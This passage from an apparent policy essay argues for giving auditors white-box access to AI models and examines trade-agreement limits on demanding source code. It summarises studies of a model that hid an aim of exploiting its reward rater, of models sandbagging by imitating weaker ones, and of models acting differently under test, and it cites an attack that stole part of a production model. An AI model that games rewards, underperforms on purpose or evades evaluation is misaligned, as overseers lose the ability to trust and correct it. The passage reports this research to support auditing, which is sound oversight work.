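The evidence is stronger for faults that a model hides. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic researchers asked four teams to investigate the version of Claude described earlier, which had learned to exploit the program that rated its answers. They didn't tell the teams what was wrong. The three teams with the weights and training data found the hidden aim, but the fourth, which could only chat with the model, did not. The experiment covered only one model and four teams. It also can't show whether the weights or the data mattered more, because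 the successful teams had both. The result therefore supports outside-the-box access at least as much as white-box access.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), by Taylor, Black and colleagues, one team trained models to underperform on purpose and another tried to identify them. Black-box methods failed when the models convincingly imitated a weaker one. Methods that examined the models' internal calculations looked more promising but were not reliable. Further training was the best way to reveal what the models could do, and sometimes a single correct example was enough. However, it also improved some models that had not been trained to underperform, so auditors could wrongly flag them. Auditors may therefore need permission to change a copy of a model as well as inspect it.

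An authority could learn most of what it needs to know about the hiring program from black-box tests, because it can create thousands of CVs and count the results. The case for white-box access is much stronger for a general-purpose model, which has too many uses for anyone to test them all and may behave differently when it detects a test.

### Letting auditors in without handing over the model

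Developers object that giving each additional outsider access creates another way for a model to be stolen. Its weights are a file that can be copied, and a company can't recall a stolen copy. Even limited access can reveal secrets. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini and colleagues reconstructed the final layer of two OpenAI models for less than $20, using only the details that the company's public interface returned with each answer.

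The risk of leaks is a good reason not to send auditors a model's weights, but most white-box tests do not require a copy. Casper and colleagues propose that auditors submit their experiments through an interface. The company's computers would calculate gradients or change internal values and return the results, without sending out the weights. For more sensitive work, auditors could use a secure room on the company's premises, under a contract that penalises leaks.

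The conditions can still make such a visit useless. Pickett's DNA expert would have been allowed to read the code but not run it. Amsterdam ran the reporters' tests itself, so the reporters had to trust its numbers. A company that controls the interface could also connect auditors to a different model than its customers use. A published fingerprint of the weights, as in the proposal for X, would make that easier to detect.

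Controlled access addresses most of the security objection, leaving mainly cost and inconvenience. Someone has to build the interface, and auditors need skilled staff and enough computing time. The EU's July regulation allows such arrangements by letting the Commission decide the technical means in each case.

### Trade agreements that protect source code

A government's power to demand source code can conflict with its trade agreements. Software companies complained that some countries, especially China, made them reveal their source code to sell there, and that local competitors could then copy it. The United States and its partners responded by banning such requirements in trade agreements. The Trans-Pacific agreement now known as the CPTPP, in force since 2018, bars governments from requiring source code as a condition for importing, selling or using software. The ban covers only mass-market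 software and excludes software used for critical infrastructure.

The 2020 agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada (USMCA) goes further. Its protection of source code is not limited to mass-market software, and it also covers any "algorithm expressed in that source code". But it allows a regulator or court to demand code for a specific investigation, inspection or court case, with safeguards against disclosure.

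A request under Article 74(13) would probably fit an exception worded like that, because it concerns one system and the authority has to give reasons. A law requiring every vendor of hiring software to submit its code before selling it probably would not fit. Critics of these clauses say governments may need routine checks because they often can't tell that a program is suspicious until someone has examined it. Supporters reply that routine disclosure is what companies fear. Article 74(13) avoids most of this dispute by making access to code a last resort, but authorities then lose the chance to find faults that nobody has complained about.

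The EU's 2020 trade agreement with the United Kingdom also forbids each side from demanding source code owned by the other's companies. The exceptions include orders from courts and competition authorities, and demands from regulators protecting the safety of users online. None of these clearly covers an investigation into age discrimination by a British hiring program, so an EU authority would probably have to rely on the agreement's general exceptions.

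In October 2023, during World Trade Organization talks on electronic commerce, the United States withdrew its support for a ban on governments demanding source code. The US Trade Representative, Katherine Tai, wanted to leave Congress room to regulate large technology companies. Business groups objected that this would help foreign governments demand American code. The text negotiators settled on in July 2024 contained no such ban. The withdrawal applied only to the talks and did not affect the USMCA clause.

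The next administration reversed this policy. In October 2025 the United States signed an agreement that bars Malaysia from requiring American companies to give access to their source code as a condition of doing business there. This wording targets demands made in exchange for market entry, and it is less clear how it would apply to a regulator investigating software already on sale.
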